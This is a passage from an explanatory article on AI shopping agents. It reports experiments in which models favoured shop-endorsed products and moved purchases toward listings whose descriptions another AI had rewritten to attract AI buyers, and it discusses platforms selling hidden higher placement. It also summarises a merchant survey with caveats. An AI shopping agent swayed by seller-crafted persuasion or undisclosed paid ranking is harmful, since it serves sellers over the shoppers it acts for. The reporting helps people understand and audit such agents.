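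The models were less likely to choose a product labelled "Sponsored" and more likely to choose one that the shop endorsed. The obvious response for a platform that sells advertising is to sell higher positions in the list and leave the label out of the data it sends to the agent. The shopper might then never learn that a seller had paid to influence the agent. So if Amazon and Meta agree on how Muse shows search results, shoppers will need to know whether sellers can pay for a higher position.

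Sellers can influence agents too. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description to attract AI buyers. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain ranged from 2.5 to 6 percentage points across shopping models. Sellers' influence over agents gives a platform a legitimate reason to police listings, but the power to police them also lets it favour its own products.

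The mock shop had no separate product pages, and most of the tests gave the agent no particular preferences. An agent asked for wide size 9 shoes has less room to be swayed by position. The models are also out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. An auditor who certified the preview would have needed to test the new version too.

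### What smaller merchants want

Most merchants can't bargain with Meta the way Amazon can. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Agent Advantage* surveyed 60 senior e-commerce managers at American merchants with annual revenue between $50 million and $1 billion. Among those with their own site or app, nearly nine in ten planned to combine sales through agents with direct sales. Fewer than three in ten would offer agents their full product range on the same terms as their own customers.

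These merchants want the extra sales but don't want to lose control of their customers, profits or brands. They have little information to plan with. Ninety per cent had already seen signs of AI shopping, but none of those with their own site or app could consistently track a visit from an AI tool through to a purchase, so these merchants can't easily tell whether agents bring in new customers or just take a fee for existing ones.

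Nearly all the merchants expected to pay commissions, subscriptions or other fees to take part. Amazon instead wants agent providers to offer it a "fair exchange of value". The difference probably comes from bargaining power, because an agent that can't shop at one medium-sized shoe retailer will usually find similar shoes elsewhere.

The survey is too small to give precise figures. Even if the 60 respondents had been a random sample, a result of 30% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. PYMNTS Intelligence also chose established merchants that were already active online, which leaves out small shops and giants such as Amazon and Walmart. The managers described their plans, which they may change once they see which sales the agents bring in.
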